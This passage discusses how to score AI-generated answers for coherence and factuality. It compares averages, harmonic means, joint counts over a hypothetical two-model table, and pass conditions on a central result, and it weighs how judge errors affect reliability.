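Averaging the two scores hides the difference between them. The wrong but clear answer scores 5 for coherence and 2 for factuality, an average of 3.5. An answer that scores 3.5 for both has the same average, although its main result may be correct and its prose merely dull. A harmonic mean would separate the two answers, giving 2.9 for the first and 3.5 for the second, but a reader who saw only the 2.9 would not know which score was low.

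Averaging the two scores separately can still hide the problem. The table shows how 100 answers from each of two invented models might divide among the four versions.

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong and clear | 0 | 40 |
| Correct but disordered | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong and disordered | 40 | 0 |

Both models give correct answers 60% of the time and clear answers 60% of the time. But all of model A's clear answers are correct, while two-thirds of model B's are wrong. Only counting the answers that are both clear and correct reveals that model B's users cannot rely on clarity as a sign of correctness.

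Another option is to make the central result a pass condition, so an answer with the wrong sample size fails however good the rest is. This matches how the manager will use the answer, since good advice about peeking cannot make up for a test half the size she needs. It also stops a model from gaining points by adding easy claims or better formatting.

The main argument against a pass condition is that it makes each checking error more serious. The informed judge described earlier accepted about 85% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If half of a set of answers were correct, a pass condition based on that judge would fail 15% of the correct answers, and about a quarter of the answers that passed would be wrong. For a calculation, a program that recomputes the result and accepts answers within 5% of it would be far more reliable.

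A pass condition also gives the same outcome to a model that makes one mistake in a good derivation and a model that writes nonsense, so developers would still need the detailed scores to see what to fix. It works better for a request for a sample size, which has a central result, than for a request to compare three statistical methods, which may not have one. For the comparison, whoever writes the test would have to decide which claims an answer must get right.

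A correct result does not guarantee a usable answer either. The correct but disordered version would pass, and so would one that reached 3,840 through two mistakes that cancelled out. An evaluator can therefore apply the pass condition first and still report coherence, completeness and the accuracy of the other claims. Reporting these is especially important if developers use the scores for training, because the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers learned to give more correct answers but not to explain them well.
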